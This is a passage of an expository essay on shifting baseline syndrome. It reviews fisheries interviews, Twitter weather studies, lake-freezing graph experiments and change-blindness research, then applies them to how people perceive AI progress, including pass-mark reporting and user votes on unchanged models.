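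## Field studies of shifting baselines in fisheries and weather

The formulas for a moving baseline don show whether baselines move outside invented examples, or how fast. Researchers have tried to find out by asking people about fish, birds and forests, and by tracking what people post about the weather.

### Three generations of fishers

Sáenz-Arroyo, Roberts and colleagues (2005) wrote in *Rapidly shifting environmental baselines among fishers of the Gulf of California* that the syndrome was widely accepted ten years after Pauly described it, but that nobody had tested it quantitatively. They interviewed 108 randomly chosen fishers in 11 Mexican communities. Fish populations there had fallen steeply over about 60 years. Forty fishers were aged 15 to 30, 34 were aged 31 to 54, and 34 were older.

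The fishers named species and fishing sites that had become depleted. They also recalled their best day's catch of Gulf grouper, the largest fish they had landed, and the year of each. Old fishers named five times as many depleted species and four times as many depleted sites as young fishers did. On their best days, they had caught up to 25 times as many grouper.

Some of this difference would appear even if nobody's sense of normal had moved. A man of 65 has watched the sea for longer than a man of 20, so he has seen more species decline, and his best day is the best of many more days. The second effect is fairly small, however. Suppose that everyone's daily catch follows the same exponential distribution, in which small catches are common and large ones increasingly rare. The expected best of *n* days is then the average catch multiplied by

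1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/*n*.

This comes to about 7.5 times the average catch after 1,000 days of fishing and 9.8 times after 10,000, so ten times the experience raises the record by only 30%. If catches were so variable that the record grew with the square root of the number of days, the old fisher's best would still be only about three times the young one's. The 25-fold figure is the top of the range, but a longer career is far from enough to explain it, so there really had been far more grouper.

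The syndrome concerns what people believe, not the fish themselves, so the better evidence for it is that few young fishers realised that large species had ever been common, or that sites close to shore had once been productive, even though people who remembered both were still alive. Young fishers had noticed declines during their own careers, and Sáenz-Arroyo and colleagues found no sign that they had experienced a slower rate of loss than older fishers. But they knew little about what had been there before they started fishing.

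Interviews elsewhere show a similar pattern. *An interdisciplinary approach to evaluate the status* reports that in Baja California only fishers over 55 perceived a drastic decrease in large groupers. In Arraial do Cabo, Brazil, 73% of the older fishermen who worked with beach seines (nets hauled in from the shore) recognised one species of shark as overexploited, while beginners thought it was naturally rare. *Local Ecological Knowledge and Scientific Data Reveal Overexploitation by Multigear Artisanal Fisheries* adds that fish that earlier crews had ignored or used as bait had become the main catch. The beginners' mistake is more telling than a short list of lost species, because they knew the shark was scarce but had the wrong explanation.

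Sáenz-Arroyo and colleagues argue that such rapid shifts help explain why society tolerates the slow loss of wildlife. But they asked about memories and did not measure tolerance. A young fisher might not know how rich the sea once was and still want strict catch limits because his own catch has halved in five years.

### Two conditions for a diagnosis

An older person who says there used to be more birds may be remembering correctly or may just be nostalgic. *Evidence for Shifting Baseline Syndrome in conservation* (Papworth, Rist, Coad and Milner-Gulland, 2009) addresses this problem by setting two conditions for diagnosing the syndrome. The environment must really have changed, and people's perceptions must fit that change and differ in the way the theory predicts. Under generational amnesia, younger or less experienced people should be less aware of the change, while under personal amnesia,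 people should believe that past conditions were the same as today's.

Applied to a decline and to differences between generations, the conditions give four possible results:

| | Older people report more decline than younger people | Both report the same |
|---|---|---|
| **Records show a decline** | Generational amnesia is plausible | No sign of generational amnesia, though everyone may have forgotten |
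| **Records show no decline** | Older people may be misremembering | There is nothing to explain |

Without records of past conditions, a researcher can't tell the first row from the second. A difference between age groups that looks like amnesia among younger people may instead come from older people misremembering the past.

Papworth and her co-authors examined villagers' knowledge of birds in England and hunters' views of their prey in Gabon and Equatorial Guinea. The bird study pointed to a loss of wildlife knowledge from one generation to the next (Imperial College London, *Village bird study highlights loss of wildlife knowledge*). In *Forest Degradation as a Potential Driver of Shifting Baseline Syndrome*, da Silva, Centeno-Alvarado and colleagues (2026) list the hunters among their supporting cases and write that younger people in such communities often underestimate how far resources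 have declined. Still, one of the bird researchers cautioned through Imperial College London that time can warp individual and collective memories, and that nothing can replace independent long-term monitoring.

A later British study, *Investigating the implications of shifting baseline syndrome on conservation*, used an online survey to ask the public about long-term change in ten bird species. It reports evidence of the syndrome and was the first to investigate whether the syndrome affects how much conservation people think a species needs.

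### How consistent the evidence is

Soga and Gaston's systematic review, *Global synthesis indicates widespread occurrence of shifting baseline syndrome* (2024), covered 73 studies from 30 countries. The studies contained 77 measures of how people of different ages or levels of experience saw their environment. Older people held the higher baseline on 55 measures and younger people on nine, while 13 were unclear or conflicting. The review's headline figure, that older people held the higher baseline in 86% of cases, excludes those 13 measures. The share of all 77 is 71%.

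For fish and other natural resources, 22 of 23 measures went the expected way, compared with 24 of 42 for climate. Soga and Gaston suggest several reasons for the difference. Fish stocks may have declined more than the climate has changed. Most of the climate studies took place in poorer countries, where people whose harvests depend on rain have reason to watch it closely at any age. Fisheries scientists also often look specifically for an effect of age, so some who found none may not have published.

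The review counts the direction of each result and ignores its size and statistical significance. In an Italian study, the youngest fishers named over 80% fewer depleted seabed species than the oldest, but the review gives it the same weight as a study that found a tiny difference. The studies' quality was also modest, averaging 2 out of 5, and only half controlled for at least one other factor, such as gender.

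Most of the studies also lacked precise records of past conditions at their own sites. Soga and Gaston doubt that false memories had much effect, because almost all the research took place where the environment really was deteriorating. Evidence of deterioration in the wider area meets the first of Papworth's conditions only loosely. If a region's fish had declined by half but its oldest fishers remembered a decline of nine-tenths, the gap between their accounts and those of young fishers would be partly due to the older fishers' error.

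Research on plant knowledge has a further difficulty, because people keep learning about plants as they get older. Hanazaki, Herbst and colleagues (2013), in *Evidence of the shifting baseline syndrome in ethnobotanical research*, reviewed 84 studies that compared knowledge of useful plants across age groups. According to da Silva and colleagues, over half documented the syndrome through age differences in knowledge. But someone who knows ten herbal remedies at 25 may know 30 at 60 without any change in the forest, so such differences are weak evidence of the syndrome unless the plants themselves have become scarcer.

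Da Silva and colleagues found little sign of the syndrome in their own fieldwork. They studied two communities in northeastern Brazil, one beside a forest damaged by fire and logging and the other beside a protected forest that a sugar company patrols. They expected young and old to differ more beside the damaged forest. They asked 210 adults in seven age groups whether each of ten native woody medicinal plants had become more common, become rarer or stayed the same since their childhood or first contact with it. The answers did not differ detectably by age in either place (*p* = 0.34 beside the damaged forest and 0.76 beside the protected one). Some older groups could name more medicinal plants, but the damage to the forest made no clear difference to that pattern.

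Da Silva and colleagues suggest that older people had passed on what they knew, or that the forest had changed too slowly for the generations to see it differently. Another possibility is that the ten plants had not become much scarcer, in which case the first of Papworth's conditions isn't met and the result doesn't count against the theory. Long-term residents beside the patrolled forest said that little had changed in recent decades, so people of all ages should agree. Satellite data showed heavier forest loss around the other community, but nobody had counted the plants, and villagers commonly grow such species in small orchards. The sample was also small once divided into seven age groups, and da Silva and colleagues call the work exploratory.

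Together, the studies make it fairly likely that young people in declining fisheries underestimate what has been lost. The evidence is weaker for climate and plants. Soga and Gaston excluded research that measured only people's support for environmental action or willingness to act, to avoid confusing attitudes with baselines, so we can't tell from their count whether people with lower baselines care less.

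### Two billion posts and the weather

Interviewers depend on what people say they remember. In *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception* (2019), the environmental economist Frances Moore, with Obradovich and other colleagues, instead studied what people had written at the time. They collected every Twitter post with a location in the continental United States from March 2014 to November 2016, which came to 2.18 billion posts by 12.8 million users. A program classed a post as about the weather if it contained any word from a fixed list, and the team checked 6,000 posts by hand.

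They measured how remarkable people found a week's temperature by counting the weather posts in each county that week. They compared the temperature with the county's average for the same week of the year in 1981–1990, the earliest decade their temperature data covered in full. They controlled for rain, cloud, humidity, the number of Twitter users, lasting differences between counties, the seasons in each state and anything that affected the whole country in a given year. Since the 1980s, some places had warmed more than others, and some had warmed in March but not in October, so the team could compare people who experienced the same temperature but had different local temperature histories.

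Moore and colleagues found that people posted more about weather that was unusual for the place and season. In counties where the previous five years had been warmer than the 1980s, people commented less on warmth and more on cold, and they did the reverse where recent years had been cooler. This pattern fits a moved baseline better than desensitization, because desensitized people would have commented less on both warmth and cold, whereas people whose idea of a normal temperature has risen should find cold more surprising than before.

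To estimate how quickly people's sense of normal temperatures shifts, they related each week's comments to the county's temperatures over the previous 15 years. In the coldest quarter of the data, a week 3 °C colder than in the 1980s drew extra comment at first, but the extra comment disappeared after more than five years of such cold. Comment on unusual heat faded even faster, but this result is less firm than the one for cold. The estimate is less precise and comes only from humid weeks, and when the team included dry heat, the initial effect shrank and the uncertainty grew.

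From the estimates for cold weather they built a formula for the baseline:

baseline = *w*₂*T*₂ + *w*₃*T*₃ + … + *w*₈*T*₈

*T*₂ is the temperature in the same week two years ago, *T*₃ the temperature three years ago and so on, and the weights *w* add up to 1. Temperatures from two to four years ago get the most weight. Unlike Frederick and Loewenstein's formula, this one leaves out the past year and everything more than eight years ago.

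As in the worked example with AI, such a baseline trails a steady trend by a fixed amount. If, for illustration, the years it draws on lie four years back on average and temperatures rise by 0.05 °C a year, the weather is always 0.2 °C warmer than people expect. A single cool year can easily hide so small a gap. Moore and colleagues applied their own weights to 40 high-emissions simulations of the 21st century. The warming became very large relative to a fixed 1981–2010 baseline but stayed just above zero relative to the moving one, and in 26% of years the country was cooler than people would expect. Moore and colleagues assume that people keep adjusting at the same speed in heat beyond anything in the data, but acknowledge that physical limits might change the response there.

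A baseline of two to eight years shifts much faster than generations replace each other, so adults were apparently revising their own idea of normal.

### Comment, mood and concern

People might have stopped mentioning extreme temperatures because they had bought air conditioners and warmer coats and the weather no longer bothered them. To check, Moore and colleagues measured the mood of posts that contained no weather words, since a drop in complaints about the cold would otherwise have looked like an improvement in mood. Two programs scored the positive and negative sentiment in each post, and the team subtracted the negative from the positive.

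Unusual cold in cold weather made posts more negative, and so did unusual heat in hot, humid weather. These effects persisted after five to ten years of continuous exposure, long after people had stopped remarking on the temperatures. A researcher who had counted only weather posts might therefore have concluded that Americans had adapted, while one who had measured only mood would have missed that they were posting less about the unusual temperatures.

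Moore and colleagues call this a "boiling frog" effect, meaning that people come to accept worsening conditions as normal and so never correct them. Their data support the claim that people come to accept the conditions, but they did not measure whether anyone took corrective measures. The main result also does not compare a slow change with a sudden one, as the boiling-frog claim requires. It describes how comments decline after a county becomes 3 °C colder and stays that way, even if the temperature could have dropped all at once.

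The mood scores also do not measure alarm. Someone can be irritable in a heat wave without thinking about climate change, or cheerful at the beach and very worried about it. Weather posts are an even poorer guide to worry. If a woman in Georgia who used to post about every hot week in May stops doing so, the count of weather posts falls by the same amount whatever her reason. She may have forgotten that May was once cooler. But she may equally have stopped because she takes the problem seriously, having concluded that the climate has changed for good, and is no longer surprised by another hot May.

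Moore and colleagues say the link between remarkable weather and belief in climate change is "not straightforward". In a simple first test, they compared counties and found that belief was related to how far local temperatures departed from the moving baseline, even after allowing for warming since the 1980s and differences between states. Recent surprises may have some influence on belief, but a comparison of counties can't show that they cause it, and people can believe in climate change without worrying about it. People also learn about the climate from scientists, newspapers and disasters. The study covers only average temperatures, and Moore and colleagues think storms, droughts, wildfires and floods may be harder to get used to.

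News coverage could also partly explain why people posted less about repeated unusual weather. Media organisations wrote less than 5% of the weather posts in a sample the team inspected, too few to explain the result on their own. But if editors give less coverage to the fifth warm winter in a row, their readers may have less reason to mention it.

### What each design can and cannot show

Interviews with different age groups can provide evidence about times and places, decades back, for which no other evidence survives. They can also uncover false beliefs, such as the Brazilian beginners' idea that a shark was naturally rare. But a single round of interviews can't show whether anyone's baseline has changed. All the studies in Soga and Gaston's review compared people of different ages at one time, rather than following the same people over the years. Young fishers may differ from old ones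 because of their schooling, their equipment or the waters they work in. A sample of working fishers also leaves out those who quit when the grouper disappeared, and they might have described the past differently.

Researchers can check whose memories are right by comparing them with independent records. *Quantifying Species Abundance Trends in the Northern Gulf of California* describes a way to turn fishers' answers into yearly abundance estimates for each group of species and compare them with known trends. Older fishers again tended to report a greater decline since 1970 than younger ones. The records have to cover the same species in the same place, and those in the Brazilian forest study did not. Records also often begin after much of the damage has happened, so a fisher who remembers more fish than the earliest survey recorded may be exaggerating, or may be remembering a time before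 the survey when there were more fish.

Social media posts record what millions of people chose to mention at the time, so they don't rely on memory. Moore and colleagues used them to estimate how quickly people adjust, which was not possible with the Gulf of California interviews. But the posts cover only 33 months, so they inferred that people get used to the cold over five years by comparing places with different weather histories. This method works less well for people who moved recently and still judge the weather by what was normal in their old home. Twitter users who share their location are also not representative of the country, and researchers can't ask them why they stopped mentioning the weather.

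Researchers cannot control what people see in any of these designs. Testing whether the form of a change affects how strongly people react requires presenting the same facts in different ways, as experimenters have since done with records of a lake's freezing.

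## Experiments on noticing gradual change

In *Binary climate data heightens perceived impact of climate change*, Liu, Snell and colleagues tested whether people see more change in a slow trend when it is presented as a series of yes-or-no outcomes. They used the example of a lake, which either freezes over in a given winter or doesn't, although the temperatures responsible differ by fractions of a degree.

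### A lake and a thermometer

The team recruited 799 Americans online and told them about Townsville, a fictional town with cold winters and a lake where people skated. Half of them, chosen at random, saw a graph of the town's average winter temperature from 1939 to 2019. The others saw a graph of whether the lake had frozen completely in each of those years. Everyone then answered three questions on a scale from 1 to 10. The team dropped people who failed an attention check or looked at the graph for less than two seconds, which left 766.

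In a later version, 247 people saw the records of one of five real lakes, or the winter temperatures at the same place.

| Average rating, 1 to 10 | Townsville, temperatures | Townsville, lake | Real places, temperatures | Real places, lake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How much climate change has affected the place | 6.6 | 7.5 | 6.7 | 7.8 |
| How much the temperature has changed | 6.6 | 7.3 | 6.6 | 8.0 |
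| How much the frequency of freezing has changed | 6.4 | 7.5 | 6.3 | 8.0 |

For Townsville, the lake group's average rating on the first question was 0.40 standard deviations higher than the temperature group's, with a 95% interval of 0.26 to 0.54. If ratings follow a bell curve, a random person from the lake group would give a higher rating than a random person from the temperature group about 61% of the time. The effect is modest, though the whole task took only two minutes. It appeared again in a repeat with 440 people. It also appeared in a repeat with 301 people that added a trend line to the temperature graph, so the temperature group had not simply overlooked the trend.

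People who had seen only the yes-or-no lake graph thought the temperature had changed more than people who had seen 80 years of temperatures. Some of this difference may reflect sound reasoning. Liu and colleagues matched each pair of simulated graphs on correlation, meaning how closely the values followed the passing years. But reducing temperatures to yes-or-no answers lowers the correlation because it discards detail. If a steadily warming series has a correlation of about 0.55 with time, and someone records only whether each winter was above or below the midpoint, the correlation falls to about 0.47. So when a lake graph and a temperature graph both have a correlation of 0.47, the lake graph implies a trend roughly a quarter steeper, relative to the ordinary variation between winters.

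The version with real lakes has a similar problem. The team picked the five of 20 candidate lakes whose freezing had changed most consistently over time, but did not select the temperature records in the same way. The yes-or-no format alone could therefore have a smaller effect than the published figure, although these problems are no reason to think the effect is zero.

Of the four quantities, the ratings come closest to measuring attention, because they capture how much change people saw in the data. Participants were not asked whether they were worried, and a person might rate the change in Townsville a 9 without caring about it.

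### Why a slow thaw looks sudden

Liu and colleagues suspected that yes-or-no data make people see an abrupt shift where there is only a steady trend. They showed each of 392 people one of six graphs, all generated with a constant rate of change, and asked whether any point was a pronounced departure from the usual pattern. Among those shown yes-or-no data about a lake, 73% said there was one, compared with 56% of those shown temperatures. The lake group also agreed more closely on the year of the supposed shift.

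People who reported a shift also rated the effect of climate change higher, at 7.65 on average compared with 6.7 for everyone else. But the imagined shift explains only roughly 15% to 22% of the difference between the two formats, at least as far as a simple question can measure it. In this experiment the lake group's average rating was about 0.77 points above the temperature group's. If the temperature group had reported shifts as often as the lake group did, and the extra people had given the same average rating as others who saw a shift, the group's average would have risen by only about 0.11 points. The same calculation from the lake group's side gives 0.17. The estimate might be higher if the question had asked how sharp the shift looked.

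To understand where the illusion comes from, Liu and colleagues built a statistical model that looks for the year in which a pattern changed. It begins by treating every year as equally likely and then compares them:

chance of a shift after year *i* ∝ (probability of the earlier data at the old level) × (probability of the later data at the new level)

In the model, the level is the chance of freezing for the lake and the average temperature for the thermometer. The model also allows for random scatter around the average temperature. A slightly warm winter may be part of a new pattern or just a warm winter, so much of a slow rise in temperature can be explained as scatter. The yes-or-no lake data have no separate allowance for scatter, because its amount depends entirely on the chance of freezing. A growing number of thaws therefore has to be explained by a change in that chance.

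In tests on 30 pairs of series, the model's probability of a shift was concentrated in fewer years for the lake data than for the temperature data. When the team set the model to assume much less scatter in the temperatures than they actually had, it gave more confident estimates of shifts there too.

Liu and colleagues call the model optimal and conclude that the illusion may be inherent in gradual yes-or-no data. This goes a little too far, because the model estimates when a sudden shift happened and doesn't allow for the chance of freezing falling a little every year, which is what actually happened. The model explains why someone looking for a shift finds one more easily in the lake's record, but someone who also considered a steady decline might not be fooled.

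The lake could also be more striking because a yes-or-no graph takes less effort to read, and because people may mind losing their skating more than they mind a warmer average. In a further test with 200 people, the team removed any mention of the lake by relabelling the same yes-or-no data as "above 29 °F" and "below 29 °F". The label explained part of the effect when the trend was hard to see, but people gave similar ratings with either label when the trend was clear.

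### Showing AI progress as "can" or "cannot"

If people overlook slow change, one remedy is to report AI progress the way the lake was reported, by stating what AI systems can do now that they couldn't do last year. Most people would find "AI can now do your tax return" easier to grasp than a rise of 14 points on an index. Such a report could also mislead them, depending on what they conclude from it.

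The lake graphs raised the same worry. "We are not hoodwinking people," Rachit Dubey, one of the researchers, told Grist, which reported that both charts represent the same amount of warming. That defence works for the claim that the lake has lost its ice, which is true and matters to skaters, but not for the pace of the change, because nearly three-quarters of the lake group wrongly concluded that the shift had been sudden. Spreading the same mistake about AI would be serious, because people argue about the pace of AI progress more than almost anything else in the field.

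The freezing point of water is also fixed, whereas someone has to choose the pass mark for an AI system. In the earlier illustration of how test scores can jump, equal steps in capability took a system's success rate on one task from 2% to 12%, 50%, 88% and 98%. With a pass mark of 10%, the system "can" do the task once its success rate reaches 12%, but with a pass mark of 80%, it can't until two steps later, at 88%. Either pass mark makes the gradual improvement look like a single leap. ARC-AGI-3 has the same problem. With a pass mark of 90%, GPT-6 Astra both passed and failed it on the day of its release, depending on whether the set-up included OpenAI's memory features.

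Reporting that a system cannot do a task may be more dangerous than reporting too early that it can. Suppose a system succeeds at breaking into one type of computer only 2% of the time. Most pass marks would rate it as unable to do so, but an attacker who can make 100 independent attempts has an 87% chance of succeeding at least once. A pass/fail chart would also hide a rise from 2% to 12%, which is the warning defenders most need, so everyone would be surprised when the system passed a step or two later.

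These faults shrink when the report covers many tasks. If 100 tasks are spread evenly from easy to hard and AI capability rises steadily, tasks change from "cannot" to "can" one after another at an even pace. People then get concrete examples and a fair idea of the speed of progress. The choice of tasks still matters, since a list of only tasks that AI has just mastered will always make progress look like a sudden breakthrough.

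A yes-or-no report is probably most useful for a decision between two options. A hospital manager deciding whether to let an AI system read scans needs to know whether it meets a standard that doctors set beforehand. An average over unrelated tests would help her little. Reports for people judging how fast AI is progressing should print the success rates next to the verdicts, with the date of each. Liu and colleagues didn't test whether seeing both kinds of graph gives people the alarm of one and the accuracy of the other, and they leave to future research whether their effect leads anyone to act.

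### Missing a change while watching for it

Liu and colleagues' participants saw 80 years at once, but people living through a change see it gradually. Simons, Franconeri and Reimer (2000) tested something closer to this in *Change blindness in the absence of a visual disruption* by slowly changing a photograph while people watched it.

Change blindness is the failure to notice a large change in a scene. Earlier experiments had always hidden the moment of change with an interruption such as a blink, a film cut or a flash of blank screen, and researchers assumed that people would notice the change without one. Simons and colleagues removed the interruption. They took 58 photographs and made a second version of each in which an object had appeared or vanished. In one pair, the chimney of a house disappears.

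Nine people saw each photograph switch instantly to an altered version, and they found 97% of the changes. Another 11 people watched the same photographs dissolve from one version to the other over 12 seconds, in steps too small to see, and found 64%. They knew something would change and were searching for it.

The change was the same size in both cases and differed only in speed. The two groups were tiny and the researchers had not set them up as a direct comparison, but a difference of 33 percentage points is too large to dismiss. For attention, it supports the boiling-frog claim that people miss a slow change they would have caught if it had been sudden. Simons and colleagues argue that the slow change is visible to anyone who happens to be looking at the right spot, but is too weak to draw the eye there.

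In the first experiment, an interruption did surprisingly little to help people notice changes. Another 13 people saw the original photograph for about 11 seconds, then a blank screen for a quarter of a second, then the altered version. They found 57% of the changes, slightly fewer than the people who watched the slow dissolve, though a difference that small could easily be due to chance. In a second experiment, however, where objects changed colour, people found more changes after an interruption than during a slow dissolve.

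The worked example of a moving baseline suggested that someone who tries a new AI model only every two years should be more surprised than someone who tries every release. The photographs suggest that a gap between viewings helps people notice change only if they remember the earlier version well enough to compare. Someone who last used a chatbot in 2023, and remembers only that it was "pretty good", may judge it the same way in 2026 and miss how much it has improved.

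The experiment shows that people can fail to perceive slow changes, but its conditions differ from those of following AI in the news. Participants looked at a photograph for twelve seconds rather than following news for several years, and they had no reason to care about the chimney as people care about their jobs. They also weren't given the kind of information about the scene that a newspaper might give about AI, which lets a person learn that AI has improved without having perceived the change.

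### Misconduct by small steps

*When misconduct goes unnoticed* (Gino and Bazerman, 2009) tested whether people approve someone else's misconduct more readily when it gets worse gradually. This is the experiment that looks most like the boiling-frog claim, but a co-author no longer believes its results.

In their first study, 76 people, mostly students, looked at photographs of jars of pennies and decided whether to approve another person's estimate of each jar's value. To approve an estimate, they had to sign a statement that they honestly believed it was within 10% of the truth. Every jar held about $10. For half the participants, the estimates were accurate for ten rounds and then jumped to about $14. For the others, the estimates rose by about 40 cents a round until they reached $14. Both groups saw identical estimates from the 11th round to the 16th.

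People earned 4% of each estimate they approved, or 56 cents on a $14 estimate. But if they approved an inflated estimate, they had a one-in-ten chance of being checked and losing $5. Approving an inflated $14 estimate therefore earned them only about six cents on average, which gave them a slight incentive to overlook the inflation.

Gino and Bazerman reported that the gradual group approved 52% of the inflated estimates, while the group that saw a sudden jump approved 24%, a large effect of around 0.86 standard deviations. Approvals in the sudden-jump group rose from 3% in the first inflated round to 37% in the sixth, so people may have soon got used to the sudden change too.

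Their second study, with 74 people, tested whether participants had come to believe the figures. After 12 rounds, participants estimated the value of some jars themselves and were paid for accuracy. The gradual group's estimates averaged $11.14, and the other group's averaged $10.23. Judging by these averages, people who saw the slow increase had moved a little over a quarter of the way from the true value towards the false one, and were approving estimates they still thought were too high.

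If the results had held up, they would have shown that small steps affect both how people act, since approval is an action, and what they believe, which the valuations measure. But in February 2025 Max Bazerman wrote on Many Co-Authors, a website where researchers account for work they published with Francesca Gino, that he had taken part in a direct replication of a representative study from the paper, and that it did not confirm the original results. He said he had lost faith in the paper's claims and no longer stood by them. He also reported that Gino had been involved in collecting the data for all four studies and that he had never had access to the raw data. FORRT's catalogue of replications for the *Journal of Experimental Social Psychology* lists one failed attempt to replicate the paper's findings, which may well be the same one.

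Harvard revoked Gino's tenure in May 2025 after allegations of academic misconduct (GBH News, *In extremely rare move, Harvard revokes tenure and cuts ties*, 2025). She denies any misconduct (Byrne, *After Losing Tenure, Francesca Gino Maintains Her Innocence*, 2025). Harvard's decision doesn't by itself show that anything was wrong with the penny-jar data. But the failed replication and Bazerman's statement are reason enough to give the figures no weight, and to stop citing the paper as proof that people tolerate AI companies' gradual lapses.

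One failed replication doesn't show that the idea is false. Gradual change may affect people's own dishonesty differently from their tolerance of other people's. *When Dishonesty Becomes the Default* (2025) lists gradual change among the factors that earlier researchers thought helped people excuse their own self-interested acts over time. This is more relevant to AI company employees who bend a rule themselves than to members of the public who read about it.

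### When threats become rarer

The experiments described so far tested whether people overlook things that get worse. *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (Levari, Gilbert and colleagues, 2018) studied what happens when things get better and found that people become harder to satisfy.

Levari and colleagues had people sort items into two categories while one category became less common. When blue dots became rare, participants began calling purple dots blue. When threatening faces became rare, they began to see neutral faces as threatening, and when unethical requests became rare, they began to object to innocent ones. Warning people in advance did not prevent this, and neither did instructing and paying them to resist it. Levari and colleagues suggest that social problems can seem impossible to solve partly because people broaden their definition of a problem as it becomes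 less common.

The effect found with dots and threats also appears in judgments of body weight. *New research suggests a basic cognitive mechanism underlies the normalization* (Dolan, 2022) describes work by Sean Devine and others in which seeing too many thin bodies changed what people considered a normal weight for women.

A simple rule, which is the range half of Parducci's theory, reproduces this behaviour. Suppose someone scores faces for menace from 0 to 100 and calls a face threatening if it scores above the middle of the range she has recently seen. At first the faces run from 0 to 100, so the dividing line is at 50 and a face that scores 40 is harmless. Later the most menacing faces disappear and the range shrinks to 0–60. The line drops to 30, and the same face now counts as threatening.

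The rule also works in reverse. If the range later stretches to 0–200, the line rises to 100, and a face that would once have been the most threatening no longer counts as a threat. A person who follows the rule therefore loosens her standards as bad cases become more common or more severe, just as she tightens them when bad cases become rarer or milder. Levari and colleagues' main result concerns the tightening, so applying it to rising danger from AI requires assuming that people's standards also loosen as things get worse.

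In some settings rarity has the opposite effect. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) point out that in visual search, such as looking for a particular object in a crowded picture, people miss a higher proportion of targets when targets are rare. They become less willing to call an ambiguous item a target, whereas the people sorting dots became more willing.

The reluctant searchers are closer to what probability theory recommends. If a share *p* of the items are targets, and both kinds of mistake are equally bad, an observer should call an ambiguous item a target only when the evidence favours it by more than

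(1 − *p*) / *p* to 1.

When half the items in a search are targets, any evidence that an item is a target is enough to call it one. When only one in 20 is a target, the evidence must be 19 times as probable if the item is a target as if it isn't. A person searching for an object can turn out to be right or wrong, but nobody can prove that a bluish purple dot is "really" blue, so a person sorting dots by colour compares each one with other recent dots. Feedback may therefore be part of the reason for the difference, since people who find out about their mistakes can learn how rare the targets are. Without feedback, they have only the recent examples to go by.

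Many judgements about AI look more like the dots, because people have no agreed boundary for a "good" answer or a "serious" incident. A user can therefore become more demanding and less impressed at the same time. As a chatbot's glaring errors become rarer, she starts to object to a clumsy sentence that she would have forgiven in 2023. As its feats become more common, each has to be better than the last to impress her. If harmful incidents became more common, the rule predicts that an incident would have to be worse before people called it serious.

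Levari and colleagues measured where people draw the line between categories, such as threatening and non-threatening faces. This concerns expectations rather than emotional reactions, since people can call a face threatening without being afraid of it. The result is still a problem for the broadest version of the boiling-frog claim, that people become ever more complacent, because participants became more sensitive to small faults. Participants' own efforts to hold their standard steady were not enough, but a written definition with examples that people look at again before each judgement would keep it steady.

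### Reading about AI and redefining the human

Erik Santoro and Benoît Monin ran the experiment in this section that is most closely related to AI. In *The AI Effect* (2023), they asked people how essential various attributes are to being human. People who had read about advances in AI rated distinctively human attributes as more essential than people who had not.

The finding gives experimental support to one part of the AI effect. If a machine can calculate, people may decide that calculating was never what made humans special and put more weight on love or morality. Like the participants who sorted dots, they redefine a category after the examples change, but they also have a motive, because most people would like to belong to a group that excludes machines.

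Santoro and Monin's result belongs with expectations too, because it concerns what people count as human. It is weak evidence about whether they are calm. A man who reads about AI and then insists that kindness matters more than cleverness may give the same rating whether he has accepted the news comfortably or is defending himself against something he finds threatening. His rating is also no basis for inferring habituation, since he may have read the news with full attention and remembered exactly what AI could do before.

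The study also compared reading about advances with not reading about them, so it can't show whether the same advances would have had a different effect if people had read about them in ten instalments.

### Comparing small AI steps with one jump

None of these experiments compares how worried people are after seeing the same AI progress in small steps or in one jump. Testing the boiling-frog claim requires that comparison, which would not be very hard to make. Researchers could pick a skill that few people have read about, on which AI systems' scores rose from 5% to 95% in published tests, and send volunteers a short bulletin on this progress every week for ten weeks.

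| Group | Week 1 | Weeks 2 to 9 | Week 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small steps | 5% | 15%, 25% and so on up to 85% | 95% |
| One jump | 5% | News about AI companies, without scores | 95% |
| No baseline | Unrelated news | Unrelated news | 95% |

The researchers would not have to deceive anyone, since the scores could be real and they would only withhold the middle ones. The second group reads company news so that it still reads about AI every week, and a difference from the first group can't come from hearing about AI more often. The third group shows how people react to the level when they have never seen a lower one.

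After the last bulletin, all participants should say what they think AI can now do, whether they noticed a change, how surprised they are and how worried they are about harm. They should also make a costly choice, such as whether to give part of their payment to a group that works on AI safety. Surprise and worry need separate questions because a large jump is surprising almost by definition.

If the small-steps group is less worried than the one-jump group, and both know the score is 95%, the boiling-frog claim has direct support. If the small-steps group is less worried only because its members underestimate the score, showing them the full record should remove the difference. If both groups are equally worried and differ only in surprise, the claim fails, at least over ten weeks.

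The one-jump group answers on the same day it gets its shock, so some of its alarm might fade within a week. The researchers should therefore question everyone again a month later. They could then report a large jump in a different skill. If the small steps only moved people's baseline for the first skill, all three groups should react to the new jump about equally. If the steps desensitized people to AI news in general, the small-steps group should react less.

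The study would need about 100 people in each group at the end to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.40 standard deviations, the size of the lake effect. For a difference half that size, it would need about 390 in each group. Either way, it would have to start with more, because some volunteers will stop reading the bulletins before the tenth week. The researchers should try to question those people too, since the boiling-frog claim is about people who have become bored with AI news.

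## Votes on AI models that did not change

Nobody has run that experiment, but hundreds of thousands of people have unknowingly taken part in something close to half of it. On a public website, they compared answers from AI models and voted for the better one. Some of those models stayed the same for months while better ones came out, so the votes are good evidence of what happened to people's expectations.

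### Complaints that a model is getting dumber

Users of almost every popular chatbot have complained that it "got dumber". In *Arena AI Model ELO History*, a post on the forum Hacker News, mayerwin describes how a model usually feels amazing at launch and slightly off a few weeks later. O'Reilly's *The AI Blues* asks whether AI is getting worse or people are getting pickier.

Sometimes the AI really has changed. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of two OpenAI models by asking each whether 1,000 numbers, half of them prime, were prime. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84% to 51%, while the older GPT-3.5's rose from 50% to 76%. The June version of GPT-4 called almost every number composite, which is correct half the time on such a list. It also no longer followed the instruction to work through the problem step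 by step, and its average answer shrank from 638 characters to four. People who used GPT-4 to check for primes that summer had good reason to complain, although the June version did better on questions that required combining several facts.

### Blind votes on frozen models

Finding out whether people change as well as models requires a model that stays the same. Chatbot Arena, the website where people cast these votes, had dozens of such models. LMSYS, a collaboration between several universities, launched the site in 2023, according to *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025). The site is now called Arena. A visitor types a prompt, sees answers from two unnamed models side by side and presses one of four buttons: the left answer is better, the right answer is better, it's a tie, or both are bad. The models' names appear only after the vote. The site pairs the models itself and favours pairs of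 similar strength because they are the hardest to rank, according to its founding paper, *Chatbot Arena* (2024).

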